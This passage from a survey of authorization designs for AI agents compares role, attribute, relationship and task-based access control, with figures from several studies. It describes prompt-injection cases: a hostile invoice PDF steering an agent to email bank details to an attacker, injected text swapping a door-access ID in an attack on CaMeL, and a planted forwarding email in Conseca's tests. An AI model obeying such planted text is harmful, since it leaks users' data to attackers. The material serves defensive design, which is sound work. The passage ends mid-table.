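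To find out whether the rules obstruct ordinary work, they used API-Bank, a set of tasks without attacks:

| Measure | Tools in the task | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls | 1 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| | 2 | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| | 3 or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| Legitimate tasks flagged as attacks | 1 | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| | 2 | – | 18.3% | 0% |
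| | 3 or more | – | 5.9% | 5.1% |

The results are good, but they don't show how often the rules would block legitimate work that starts from outsiders' text. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms only on API-Bank. They used no labels or rules in their tests with several cooperating agents, because the tools were simulated and described in too little detail to label.

Dana's task is work of this kind. If the invoices arrive through an outside mail or cloud service, the tool that reads them has external, unfiltered output. Correcting the ledger and emailing the auditor are sensitive actions that come after it. The main rule would block the message to the attacker, but it would also block the correction and the summary. The agent could still read but could no longer write or send, which is a milder form of the privilege drop that David C favours. The rule does not cover reading, so it would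 not keep the agent out of the rest of the legal archive.

The company could change the response from "deny" to "ask". Dana would then see a warning and could choose to block the call, allow it once or always allow that pattern. The last choice adds a permanent exception for the path from the invoice tool to the email tool, which would also cover an email to the attacker. Such exceptions can build up just as permissions do in a role.

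Access decisions also depend on correct labels. On API-Bank, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would remove the false alarms but would also let an attacker's text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

A language model produced the labels, and people then checked them. Across InjecAgent's 80 tools, their agreement was 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For sensitivity it was only 0.77. The model rated a tool for opening web pages as low in sensitivity, but the reviewers rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. With the model's label, the main rule would not have applied to that tool.

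The labels also stay fixed while the agent runs, so a tool that opens both the auditor's letters and suppliers' PDFs has the same integrity label for both. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this limit but defend fixed labels as predictable and easy to audit.

### Whether rules should check arguments

Ji and colleagues avoid basing their main rules on the arguments of a call, because attackers can influence what the model writes there. They demonstrate the danger with an attack on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the model reads any outside text. A homeowner asks the agent to give door access to a daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. The agent correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added text to the message claiming that the daughter's ID is a different one, so the agent gives the attacker access.

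The same attack is also a reason to check a tool call's arguments. Both calls were in the plan, and only the ID was wrong. The door tool has the same label whether the ID belongs to the daughter or to the attacker, so a rule based on that label has to allow the call in both cases or block it in both. The email tool in Dana's task has the same problem.

Whether an argument check is safe depends on how the rule uses the argument. If a rule permits an email because the agent entered "reconciliation" in a "reason" field, an attacker can satisfy it by getting the agent to write that word. If the rule requires the recipient to match the auditor's address in the company directory, changing the recipient makes the call fail, so the attacker would have to alter the directory. An argument is weak evidence that a call is justified, but it also determines part of what the call does, so a rule can restrict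 it to limit the call's effects.

Other systems do check arguments. Ji and colleagues cite Progent and Security Analyzer as frameworks whose rules can match on arguments, and rules in their own language can too. They suggest using this, for instance, to verify that an email address belongs to a trusted domain. The pattern has to be strict. One of their examples accepts any web address containing a given string, so an attacker could get an address of their own accepted by including that string anywhere in it.

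In the critical infrastructure deployment described earlier, most refusals came from argument checks, which is practical evidence in their favour. But they take more work than labels, because someone has to write conditions for each tool, whereas SEAgent's main rule covers every tool with the relevant labels. They also suit short, structured values better than free text. For example, a check on the recipient would not detect bank details in the body of a message to the auditor.

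### Stale facts and policies that are hard to review

Fetching every attribute for every call takes time, so systems often store copies. Hu and colleagues warn that a change in someone's access then has no effect until the copies are refreshed. If the decision point refreshes its copies at minutes 20 and 30, and the manager withdraws the ledger approval at minute 25, it will treat the approval as valid for another five minutes. They give the example of a ship, which can safely store its crew's attributes for a whole voyage because the crew hardly changes. An agent's task attributes change within minutes, so the decision point should fetch them for each call, even if it stores facts that change less often, such as Dana's department.

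With ABAC, auditors also can't simply look up who has access, as they can with roles. Hu and colleagues write that the owner of a resource may have to simulate a request from every known subject to find out. For a company with 200 agents and 5,000 contracts, a full review would take a million simulated requests, and the results would hold only for the attribute values at that moment. The list of agents that can read contract 118 might be empty before Dana's task starts and include Dana's agent by minute 10.

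Writing the policy also takes a lot of work. Many organisations have never written down how they decide who gets access. Hu and colleagues give the example of a data owner who considers whether they know the person asking. Organisations have to turn such habits into explicit rules, agree on what each attribute means and keep the values accurate. Hu and colleagues caution that the long-term cost of ABAC may exceed its benefits, and recommend starting with resources that are already well defined and documented.

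Auditors can still review the rules and the list of people and programs that may set each attribute. For contract 118, they would need to check who can change the task's purpose, the supplier list and the supplier field in the contract database. Anyone who can change all three can give an agent access to the contract, even without permission to read it themselves.

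## Relationship-based access: permissions found by following links

The attribute rule for contract 118 compared the contract's supplier with a list that the gateway kept for the task. The company's records already connect Dana to the contract, because Dana handles an invoice that belongs to it. ReBAC stores such connections as links and bases its decisions on them.

Social networks made this kind of rule familiar, for example by letting people share a photo album with friends of friends. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, gave it a formal model and argued that hospitals and other organisations could use it too. A relationship holds between two people, so two "friend" relationships can be chained to give "friend of a friend". Roles can't be chained this way because each describes only one person. One relationship rule can therefore cover every contract in the company, where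 RBAC would need a role for each.

### Tuples and derived relations

The best-known system of this kind is Google's Zanzibar, which stores permissions for hundreds of services, including Calendar, Drive and YouTube (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019). Each link is a tuple of an object, a relation and a subject. The tuple (video X, viewer, Alice) lets Alice view video X. The subject can also be a set of users, so the tuple (video X, viewer, members of group 1) lets everyone in group 1 view the video, and groups can contain other groups.

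A check asks whether user U has relation R to object O. In the simplest case, the answer is yes if either of these holds:

- There is a tuple (O, R, U).
- There is a tuple (O, R, S), where S is a set of users, and a further check finds that U belongs to S.

The second condition runs the same check again on another object, so the whole evaluation is a search through a graph.

Many permissions follow from others, and storing a tuple for each would be wasteful. Administrators can instead write rules that derive one relation from another. A rule may use the same object, as when every editor of a document is also a viewer, or a neighbouring one, as when everyone who can view a folder can view the documents in it. Rules can also combine sets of users:

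| Operation | Possible rule in Dana's company |
|---|---|
| Union | Legal staff may read a contract, and so may anyone who handles an invoice under it |
| Intersection | An agent may read a contract if it acts for a reader and its task includes the contract |
| Exclusion | Readers may read a contract unless the legal department has blocked them |

Exclusion needs extra care because losing the link that records a block gives access back, whereas losing a link under union or intersection can only take access away.

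Fong writes rules of this kind in a modal logic, a formal language that describes a graph as seen from one of its nodes. The expression ⟨parent⟩ means "follow a parent link", and the letter *a* means "the requester is here". The rule ⟨parent⟩⟨parent⟩ *a* therefore gives access to the owner's grandparents. The system evaluates the rule with a depth-first search that goes no deeper than the number of nested steps in the rule.

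### The path to contract 118

Fong's links connect only people, but Zanzibar's can also connect objects to each other, which the invoice example requires. Three tuples matter:

| Object | Relation | Subject | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 118 | invoice | Invoice 307 | Invoice 307 belongs to contract 118 |
| Invoice 307 | handler | Dana | Dana handles invoice 307 |
| Dana | agent | Agent 9 | Agent 9 acts for Dana |

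In Fong's notation, the rule for agents that want to read a contract is ⟨invoice⟩⟨handler⟩⟨agent⟩ *a*. At minute 12 the gateway asks whether Agent 9 may read contract 118:

1. The decision point looks up the invoices that belong to contract 118 and finds invoice 307.
2. It looks up the handlers of invoice 307 and finds Dana.
3. It looks up the agents that act for Dana and finds Agent 9.
4. Agent 9 is the requester, so the decision point allows the read.

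If the manager reassigns invoice 307 from Dana to a colleague, the change deletes the invoice's link to Dana. The second step of the search then finds only the colleague. Agent 9 does not act for the colleague, so the search finds no match and the gateway blocks the call. But if Dana handles another invoice under the same contract, the search finds that path and the agent can still read the contract.

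Deleting the link between Dana and Agent 9 ends all the access the agent had through Dana. Deleting the link between the invoice and the contract closes this route for everyone who handles the invoice.

A similar rule could protect the bank details. The gateway could send email only to recipients linked to the company's audit. It would then allow the auditor's address and block the address in the PDF, provided the attacker cannot add a link.

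Relationship graphs are also easier to review than attribute rules. Zanzibar's Expand operation returns the users and groups that have a given relation to an object. An auditor could use it to list the readers of contract 118 without simulating a request from every agent.

### A well-connected user gives the agent a wide reach

The graph would have allowed the same read at minute 0, before the agent found the mismatch, because none of the three links depends on the agent's progress. Even accurate links can give the agent far more access than its task needs. If Dana has handled invoices from 300 suppliers over the years, Agent 9 can read the contracts for all of them, even if only 40 sent invoices in March. The attribute rule at least limited the agent to suppliers whose invoices it had opened.

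Links to groups of resources widen access further. In one example from *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum* (2025), a user with write access to a "smart home" also gets write access to its lights and security cameras. Likewise, a single link from Dana to the legal archive could give access to every contract in it, including any the legal department adds later.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) considers ReBAC the closest existing model to what multi-agent systems require, but argues that it needs extending. Existing ReBAC systems treat delegation as a static relationship, but an agent needs authority for a single task. They also have no built-in way to link all the accesses that belong to the same task.

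Like the attribute rule, the graph returns the same result whether the price mismatch or the PDF prompted the request. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish a graph of delegated authority from a graph of where information came from and where it can go. They argue that a system should evaluate both at each tool call, because the first determines what authority is available and the second determines whether the agent may use that authority in response to the content that led to the call.

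### Adding and deleting links during a task

The company can make access follow the task by adding the task to the graph. Suppose access to a contract requires a link between the contract and the agent's current task, as well as the path through Dana. At minute 12, a program outside the agent confirms the mismatch and adds a link between contract 118 and the task. It deletes the link once the agent has explained the difference. At minute 20, it adds a similar link for the ledger entry. When the manager deletes that link at minute 25, the agent's next attempt to write to the entry fails, but Dana's own links are unchanged.

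If the right links existed at the right times, the agent would have the access it needs and little more. But something has to decide which links to add, and the existing graph shows only that Dana is connected to the contract, not whether the task needs it. As with active roles and the task's purpose, the agent should not be able to set these links itself.

Deleting links is easier to automate. In Fong's model, every request takes place in a context, which has its own links and inherits those of the contexts above it. In a hospital example, a cardiologist gets access to a patient's records through a referral link in the context for the patient's case. When the case closes, the system removes the context, which also deletes the link.

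In the same example, a doctor adds a link that lets the patient's wife act for him while he is in an artificial coma. The doctor puts the link in the top-level context, so it remains after the treatment ends, until someone deletes it. An "acts for" link between Dana and Agent 9 would also outlast its task if it were in the top-level context, so it belongs in the context of the March reconciliation. Fong relies on the user to choose the context of a request, but for an agent, the gateway should choose it.

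Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, developed a relationship model specifically for agents. They built it with OpenFGA, an open-source system based on Zanzibar that can attach conditions to links. An agent may read a document only if all of the following hold:

- Some person may read the document.
- A chain of delegation links leads from that person to the agent, and every condition on those links holds. A condition might be that the delegation is less than an hour old.
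- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the document. A scope is an area of work, such as a project or department.

Ibrahim and Li add these rules to an organisation's existing ones without changing what people may do. They prove that, under stated assumptions about the existing rules, an agent gets access only when all three requirements hold. The agent loses access if its session leaves the scope or the last valid delegation chain breaks.

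The scope narrows the agent's reach, but someone has to decide how large the scope should be. One that covers only the finance department excludes contract 118, while one that covers the whole company includes every contract Dana can read. Administrators face the same choice when they set a role ceiling, but with scopes they can move a session from one to another during the task.

The proof also leaves a gap when one agent works for several people. It guarantees that some authorised person has delegated to the agent, but not that the agent is doing that person's task. If Agent 9 also works for a company lawyer and has an active session in the legal department, it could use the lawyer's access while reconciling Dana's invoices. Giving the agent a separate identity for each user and task would prevent this.

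Changing links during a task also creates new ways to fail. Tallam reports two faults in a commercial AI platform, neither of which involved an attacker. In one, the software failed to tie a session to its workspace and silently continued with access beyond that workspace. In the other, the software reported success without tying the session to the workspace, so the user's later actions ran without the intended limit. The fix for the first fault was to reject the request. Dana's gateway should do the same if it cannot add or read a task link.

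### Speed, and checks that read an old graph

Searching a graph for every request can be fast enough to work at very large scale, as Zanzibar showed. When Pang and colleagues described it in 2019, it held more than 2 trillion tuples and served more than 10 million requests per second. They report that 95% of checks took less than 10 milliseconds over three years of use. In a sample week in December 2018, the 95th-percentile time for the most common type of check peaked at about 11 milliseconds.

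These results come from services in which people change permissions far less often than they use them, and read requests outnumbered writes by about a hundred to one. Agents shift this balance toward writes because every task adds and deletes links.

Ibrahim and Li tested such a workload on simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack. One in five operations added links for an agent, a session and its scope. In the largest test, with about 786,000 tuples, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, about 1.3 times as long as in the version without agents. The mean time was 2.2 times that of the version without agents, so some checks were much slower. Even so, the delay is small compared with the time a language model usually takes to produce its next call.

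Zanzibar is fast partly because it keeps copies of the graph in more than 30 locations, so a server can answer from a nearby one. That copy may be a few seconds old. Suppose the legal department deletes the link between invoice 307 and contract 118, then adds confidential settlement terms to the contract. If the agent asks to read the contract moments later and the server checks a copy from before the deletion, it finds the old path and gives the agent the new terms. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

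Their solution is a consistency token called a zookie, which encodes a time:

1. When someone saves new content, the document service asks Zanzibar for a token and stores it with the content. The token's time is later than that of every earlier change to the permissions.
2. When someone asks to read the content, the service sends the token with the check.
3. Zanzibar evaluates the check on a version of the graph at least as recent as the token.

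In the example, the token that comes with the settlement terms is newer than the deletion, so the check cannot use the old path. Zanzibar can still use any version of the graph that is recent enough, and can answer most checks from a nearby copy.

The token protects new content, but it doesn't make every withdrawal take effect at once. If nobody has changed the contract since the deletion, the contract's token is older than the deletion, and the agent may still be able to read the contract for a short time. To rule this out, the gateway can send the token that Zanzibar returned when the legal department deleted the link. But the gateway has to receive that token first, and checks with very recent tokens are slower because they often need data from a distant region.

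Zanzibar treats edits more strictly. Before changing content, a service requests a check against the latest version of the graph. If Dana's company did this for the ledger, a write the agent proposed just after the manager's withdrawal would fail, even if some copies of the graph still contained the old link.

### Withdrawing one of several delegations

Revocation becomes harder when agents delegate to each other. Suppose Agent 9 passes contracts to a document agent, which sends foreign-language pages to a translation agent at another company. The purchasing department's agent also uses the document agent. If the company withdraws Agent 9's delegation to the document agent, should the other two agents lose their authority?

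Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its authority as long as one independent path to it remains valid. They start from a set of trusted roots, such as the company itself. Let reach(G) be all the agents that delegation links connect to a root in graph G. When someone withdraws link e, the agents that lose authority are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so the formula gives the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal but not after it. An agent therefore loses its authority exactly when every path to it used the withdrawn link.

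In the example, no agent below Agent 9 loses authority, because the path through purchasing remains. A system that revokes everything below the deleted link would stop both the document agent and the translation agent, interrupting purchasing's work. If purchasing did not use the document agent, both agents should lose their authority, but a system that covers only agents within Dana's company would leave the translation agent's authority in place.

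When a company withdraws several delegations at once, the system has to remove all of those links before it searches the graph. Suppose the company withdraws both Agent 9's and purchasing's delegations to the document agent. Either withdrawal alone would remove nobody, because the other path would remain. A system that calculates the two results separately and combines them would therefore leave both agents active, even though neither has a valid path. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random graphs, the separate calculation missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

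They also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for programs that combine several agents. The table shows how often each method revoked exactly the right agents across 1,960 withdrawals of a single link.

| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Revoke everything below the link | 35.7% |
| Revoke only within one organisation | 49.0% |
| VERA | 100% |

VERA scored perfectly because Liu and colleagues used its formula to define the right answer. The other two figures are more informative, since they show that simpler methods often give a different result. It is less clear how often this would happen in practice, because the runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input that the researchers designed. In 13 of these, at least one agent received authority from several others.

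Companies that work together may not want to share their whole delegation graph, so VERA uses signed evidence. Each agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. This prevents anyone from making an agent appear cut off by leaving out a valid path, unless the operator signs a false list. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the affected agents took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the evidence took about half a second. A system does this work when it processes a withdrawal, so the work does not slow down each tool call.

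The formula is correct only if each path is sufficient on its own. If ledger changes need approval from both the manager and the financial controller, the agent should lose access when either approval is withdrawn, but VERA's rule would preserve access as long as the other approval remained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different formula. They also leave open how quickly everyone who must act on a withdrawal learns of it.

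Even when one path is enough to grant access, that path may be unrelated to the current task. After the company withdraws Agent 9's delegation, the document agent keeps its authority through purchasing and could use it to continue Dana's cancelled job. To prevent this, each delegation would have to specify its task, and an access check would have to count only the paths that belong to the current task.

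## Predicting the permissions a task will need

Tying a delegation to a task helps only if the system knows which permissions the task needs. Roles, attributes and relationships describe people and resources, but they don't show what reconciling the March invoices will involve. Task-based authorization bases permissions on the task itself. Early versions relied on a predefined workflow. Recent ones use a language model or a trained classifier to predict the permissions from the user's request.

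### Permissions tied to a workflow

In *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, Thomas and Sandhu (1997) modeled authorization on the signature on a paper form. When a manager signs a purchase order, the signature permits certain actions for a limited time, and the manager takes responsibility for them. Thomas and Sandhu wanted software to do the same, switching permissions on and off as work progresses. Otherwise, they warned, permissions come on "too early or too late" and probably stay on long after the task ends.

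Their basic unit is the authorization-step, the equivalent of one signature. It specifies who may grant it, which permissions it enables and how many times the holder may use each one. Conventional access control records a permission as a combination of a subject, an object and an action. Thomas and Sandhu add a usage count, U, and the authorization-step, AS:

P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

Every permission therefore belongs to one step of one task. In Dana's company, approving a ledger correction could be such a step. Any finance manager may grant the approval, which permits one write to one entry. After that write, the count of remaining uses reaches zero and the permission ends. The manager can also put the step on hold, which disables the permission until someone reinstates it.

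Rules can make steps depend on each other, for instance by requiring that one come before another or that two never be valid at the same time. RBAC does not provide this control over sequences.

But someone has to describe the steps before the work begins. This works for purchase orders, which follow the same route every time. Dana's agent chooses each step based on what it has just read, so nobody could have written its workflow in advance.

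### A language model that judges the task

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, define the permissions of a task t as a set of pairs:

Π(t) = {(s, x) : s ∈ tools(t), x ∈ operations(t, s)}

Here tools(t) contains the tools that the task needs, and operations(t, s) contains what the task needs to do with tool s, such as read or write. The system grants these permissions when the task starts, and they are valid only while it runs. For Dana's whole job, the set would be {(invoices, read), (ledger, read), (contracts, read), (ledger, write), (email, send)}.

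Older task-based systems look the set up in a table of known tasks, which fails when an agent comes up with a new one. Fleming and colleagues propose replacing the table with a language model:

1. The agent submits its goal.
2. The model receives the goal, a list of tools with a risk score for each, and fixed principles such as "prefer read-only access".
3. The model proposes a set of permissions, calculates the overall risk and estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1.
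4. If the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a security officer reviews the request. Otherwise the system approves it and issues a short-lived token.

The suggested overall risk score is the highest score of any tool in the set. In one example, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall scores 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup scores 7.0, so the overall risk is 9.5. The model's uncertainty is 0.75. These values exceed the thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty, so the request goes to a human, who approves a token that lasts ten minutes. In another example, an agent wants to count new sales leads and post the total to a chat channel. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves the request automatically.

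Fleming and colleagues made up these numbers to illustrate the design and ran no experiments, so it is unknown how often the model would propose the right set. The risk formula also ignores dangerous combinations because it takes the maximum score. If reading supplier records and sending email each score 5, the pair also scores 5, even though together they are enough to send out bank details.

Fleming and colleagues suggest estimating uncertainty by running the model several times, or asking several models, and measuring how much the answers differ. This can detect a confusing request, but it is little help in predicting what the agent will find once it starts work. Reconciling invoices is a routine request, so the answers would probably agree, and they could all leave out the contract.

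Even a correct set gives the agent some permissions before it needs them. If a security officer approves all five pairs at minute 0, the agent holds them as standing permissions until the task ends, even while it reads the hostile PDF.

The pairs also leave out important details such as the recipient, so (email, send) covers both the auditor's address and the attacker's. Surapani and colleagues describe an alternative, an "authorization envelope", which also limits the objects, the recipients, the time window and how far the agent may delegate. In their view, turning a sentence like Dana's into such limits and enforcing them is an unsolved problem.

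### Conseca: a policy written from trusted context

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) attempt part of this. Their system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for every user request. For each kind of tool call, the policy specifies whether the agent may make the call, what conditions its arguments must meet, and why. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy. Nothing the agent reads during the task can change the policy or the result of a check.

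The model that writes the policy receives only the request, the tools' documentation and context that the developers have marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted context included the date, the users' email addresses and the names of files and folders. It did not include the contents of emails or files, although the agent doing the task could read them.

In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent emails about work. The policy forbids deleting email. It permits sending email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The written explanation of the sending rule is stricter than the rule, because it requires the recipient to be on a list of known work users. The rule would accept any address at the company, and even bob@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely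 on experts to catch such mismatches between a rule and its explanation.

For Dana's task, the company directory could be part of the trusted context. The model could then write a rule that permits email only to the auditor's address, which would block the message to the address in the PDF.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, running each task five times. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. Conseca sometimes blocked actions that were useful but not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary to it, and the simple agent in the test did not find another way.

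The Conseca evaluation also included a planted email asking the reader to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mailbox. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. A task-specific policy should behave this way, but a single planted message is weak evidence of how well Conseca resists attacks.

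Google has since added Conseca to Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, as an optional setting that is off by default.

Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer makes Conseca poor at predicting actions that depend on data it hasn't seen. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, which the policy writer can't read. Developers can trust more of the context to get a more accurate policy, but this gives attackers more ways to influence the policy.

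### Noyan's test on 600 tasks

Noyan's evaluation, published in September 2026, measures how accurate such predictions are. It uses the 600 tasks from the fictional company described earlier, each labelled with the smallest set of the 15 permissions that it needs. Independent expert labels matched these almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa = 0.967). Noyan trained a classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

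The system grants a permission only if the department's role ceiling includes it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no fixed prohibition rules it out.

The classifier is a small language model with 355 million parameters, and training it took about fourteen minutes on one graphics card. It reads the task description and returns a probability for each permission. The system grants a permission if its probability is above a threshold, and riskier permissions have higher thresholds. Noyan recommends thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

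The same three risk tiers determine the weights. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, for a total of 31. Noyan measured how much of this total each combination of controls removed, compared with giving every agent all fifteen permissions.

| Controls | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
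| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role ceiling, classifier and prohibitions | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding the classifier to predict each task's permissions removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role ceiling, which limits permissions by department. The role ceiling is a harder baseline to beat than giving every agent all fifteen permissions, since a company that uses roles already does better than that.

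The drawback is that about one task in five lacks a permission it needs, and then fails or has to ask for help. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 30%.

Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that real deployment would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and precision to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the fifteen kinds. Noyan tried six threshold settings with the trained classifier and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received the list of permissions and six examples. No setting met both requirements.

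| Classifier and setting | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| *Noyan's standard* | *under 10%* | *at least 0.90* |
| Trained classifier, recommended | 21% | 0.915 |
| Trained classifier, strictest | 27% | 0.941 |
| Trained classifier, loosest | 16% | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, recommended | 14% | 0.865 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 0.697 |

Noyan improved both figures by using a fixed list instead of the trained classifier for the decision about external email. Precision rose to 0.940, and the share of tasks missing a permission fell to 18%, which is still well above the limit.

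Three permissions accounted for 58% of the over-grants, and one of them, "read the database", accounted for a quarter of the total. Noyan attributes this to overly broad permissions. "Read the database" covers both harmless and sensitive data, so a classifier cannot grant access to one without the other. Splitting that permission should therefore help. The under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no similar fix is available for them.

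A real company may also get worse results. The tasks are synthetic and none contains an attack, although a poisoned description could lead the classifier to grant too many permissions. The training and test tasks come from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs and could do worse in a new one.

*CAPMAS* (2026) reports a better result with a much longer list of tools. A model that matches requests to tool descriptions retrieved exactly the right privileges for about 91% of requests, and never selected more than 10 of the 3,176 tools. These requests were also synthetic, and the model had seen descriptions of the tools during training. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested more detailed predictions, of read, write and execute permissions for individual files in 120 terminal tasks. According to *Task-Conditioned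 Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), even leading models withheld access that the tasks needed and granted access that the tasks didn't need.

### Why withholding a needed permission raises the score

Noyan's exposure score counts every permission the system removes, including those the task needs, so a system that grants nothing scores 100%. If a task needs three permissions with a total weight of 6, a system that grants only those three removes 25 of the 31 total points and scores 81%. If it also withholds one of the three, with a weight of 3, it removes 28 points and scores 90%, but the task can no longer finish.

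This explains why adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised the score only from 84.2% to 84.4%. The ceiling removed one permission from each of two tasks. Both tasks needed the permission they lost, so the whole gain came from under-grants.

The ideal score is the one a classifier gets by leaving each task with exactly the permissions it needs. At the recommended setting, the classifier left each task with permissions weighing 4.89 on average, of which 0.53 was unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed an average weight of at least 4.36, so a perfect classifier would have scored at most about 86%. A higher score would mean that the system was withholding needed permissions. Noyan therefore says that the exposure score must be read together with the share of tasks left without permissions they need.

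### Fixed bans on risky combinations

The prohibitions in Noyan's system remove one of two permissions that are risky together. For example, an agent that can read the database loses the ability to make web requests, because it could use them to send the data out. Noyan exempted departments whose written policy describes work that needs both permissions. Finance is exempt from the ban on combining database access with external email, so the prohibitions would not protect the bank details from Dana's agent.

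The prohibitions never removed anything when the trained classifier was in place, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then applied the prohibitions directly to the role ceilings to test them as if an attacker had bypassed the classifier.

| Department | Weight of ceiling before | After | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 6.0% |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 22.2% |
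| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 31.1% |

The other three departments had no forbidden pair in their ceilings, so nothing changed for them.

The blocked tasks were almost all harmless. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 never used both permissions in a forbidden pair. In Data and Analytics, for example, 28 tasks needed web requests, and none of them needed to read uploaded files. But the department's ceiling includes both permissions, so the rule against combining them removed web requests from every task.

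Noyan suggests checking the pair during the task instead. The system would let an agent make web requests until it read an uploaded file, then block any further requests. In principle, this would avoid almost all the unnecessary blocks, but Noyan has not tested it with a running agent.

### When there is no smallest set

Noyan's labels rest on the assumption that each task has one smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026) checked this assumption in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services.

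A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose the agent needs to read a contract, and the company's document system offers only two permissions that allow this:

| Permission | What it allows | Operations | Operations that change data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reader | Read contracts, read court files, read board minutes | 3 | 0 |
| Supplier editor | Read contracts, change suppliers' bank details | 2 | 1 |

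The agent can do the task with either "supplier editor" or "legal reader", but not with less. Neither permission is a subset of the other. "Supplier editor" allows fewer operations, but "legal reader" doesn't let the agent change anything. Which one is smaller depends on whether the company worries more about leaks or tampering.

Xu defines this in general terms. Let M(s) be the operations that permission s allows. A grant F is a set of one or more permissions, and it allows every operation in A(F), the union of their sets M(s). The grant is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of A(F). A task has a unique smallest set if exactly one set A(F) comes from a minimal grant. The example has two such sets, {read contracts, read court files, read board minutes} and {read contracts, change bank details}.

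Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs use Microsoft's email, files and other services. Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in its tables. When a program acts for a user with a work account, 29.8% of these tasks have no unique smallest set of permissions. The figure is 30.7% when the program acts on its own and 33.3% for personal accounts, although the last figure is based on only 24 tasks. For tasks generated from Google's tables, it is 3.2%. These figures describe the tables, so real agents may encounter tasks with no unique smallest set more or less often.

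Permissions that are each sufficient for the same task can differ greatly in how much access they give. For the Microsoft task of listing and creating records of the access that users have given to apps, one sufficient permission reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a program can request an operation) and another reaches 11. Microsoft gives both its highest risk level, 4. In the two groups with enough data, Microsoft's scale gave the same level to 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs of competing permissions. A coarse scale like Noyan's, with weights from 1 to 3, could also give the same weight to such different permissions.

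More detailed measures can disagree about which grant gives an agent less access. To read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can use either a permission that allows 286 operations, of which 144 change data, or one that allows 565 operations, of which 61 change data. Xu compared grants by the number of operations, the number that change data, the number of services reached and whether they included administrative functions. At least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of competing pairs at Google and for 15.7% to 23.4% in the two main groups at Microsoft.

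Language models are good at avoiding grants that are plainly too large, but less good at choosing among the rest. Xu offered six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger grants for Microsoft tasks. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as small as the chosen grant on all four measures and smaller on at least one. A test that checks only whether the chosen grant is minimal would miss nearly all of these poor choices.

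Service providers could remove many of the ties by offering narrower permissions. In the small example, a permission to read only contracts would be the unique smallest set. Until such permissions exist, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. For Dana's agent, the legal department would choose between exposing court files and risking a change to a supplier's bank details.

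Xu's tasks specify exactly which operations the agent will perform. If the agent can choose between plans, even more alternative sets of permissions may suffice. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) therefore defines a task's needs as a family of permission sets, each sufficient for at least one plan. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for an adequate plan that its existing permissions allow, and request more only if it finds none.

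### What a prediction at minute 0 misses

Dana's request is to reconcile the March supplier invoices and send the auditor a summary. A system that predicts permissions from this sentence would get some of them right:

| Permission | Evidence in the request | Likely prediction |
|---|---|---|
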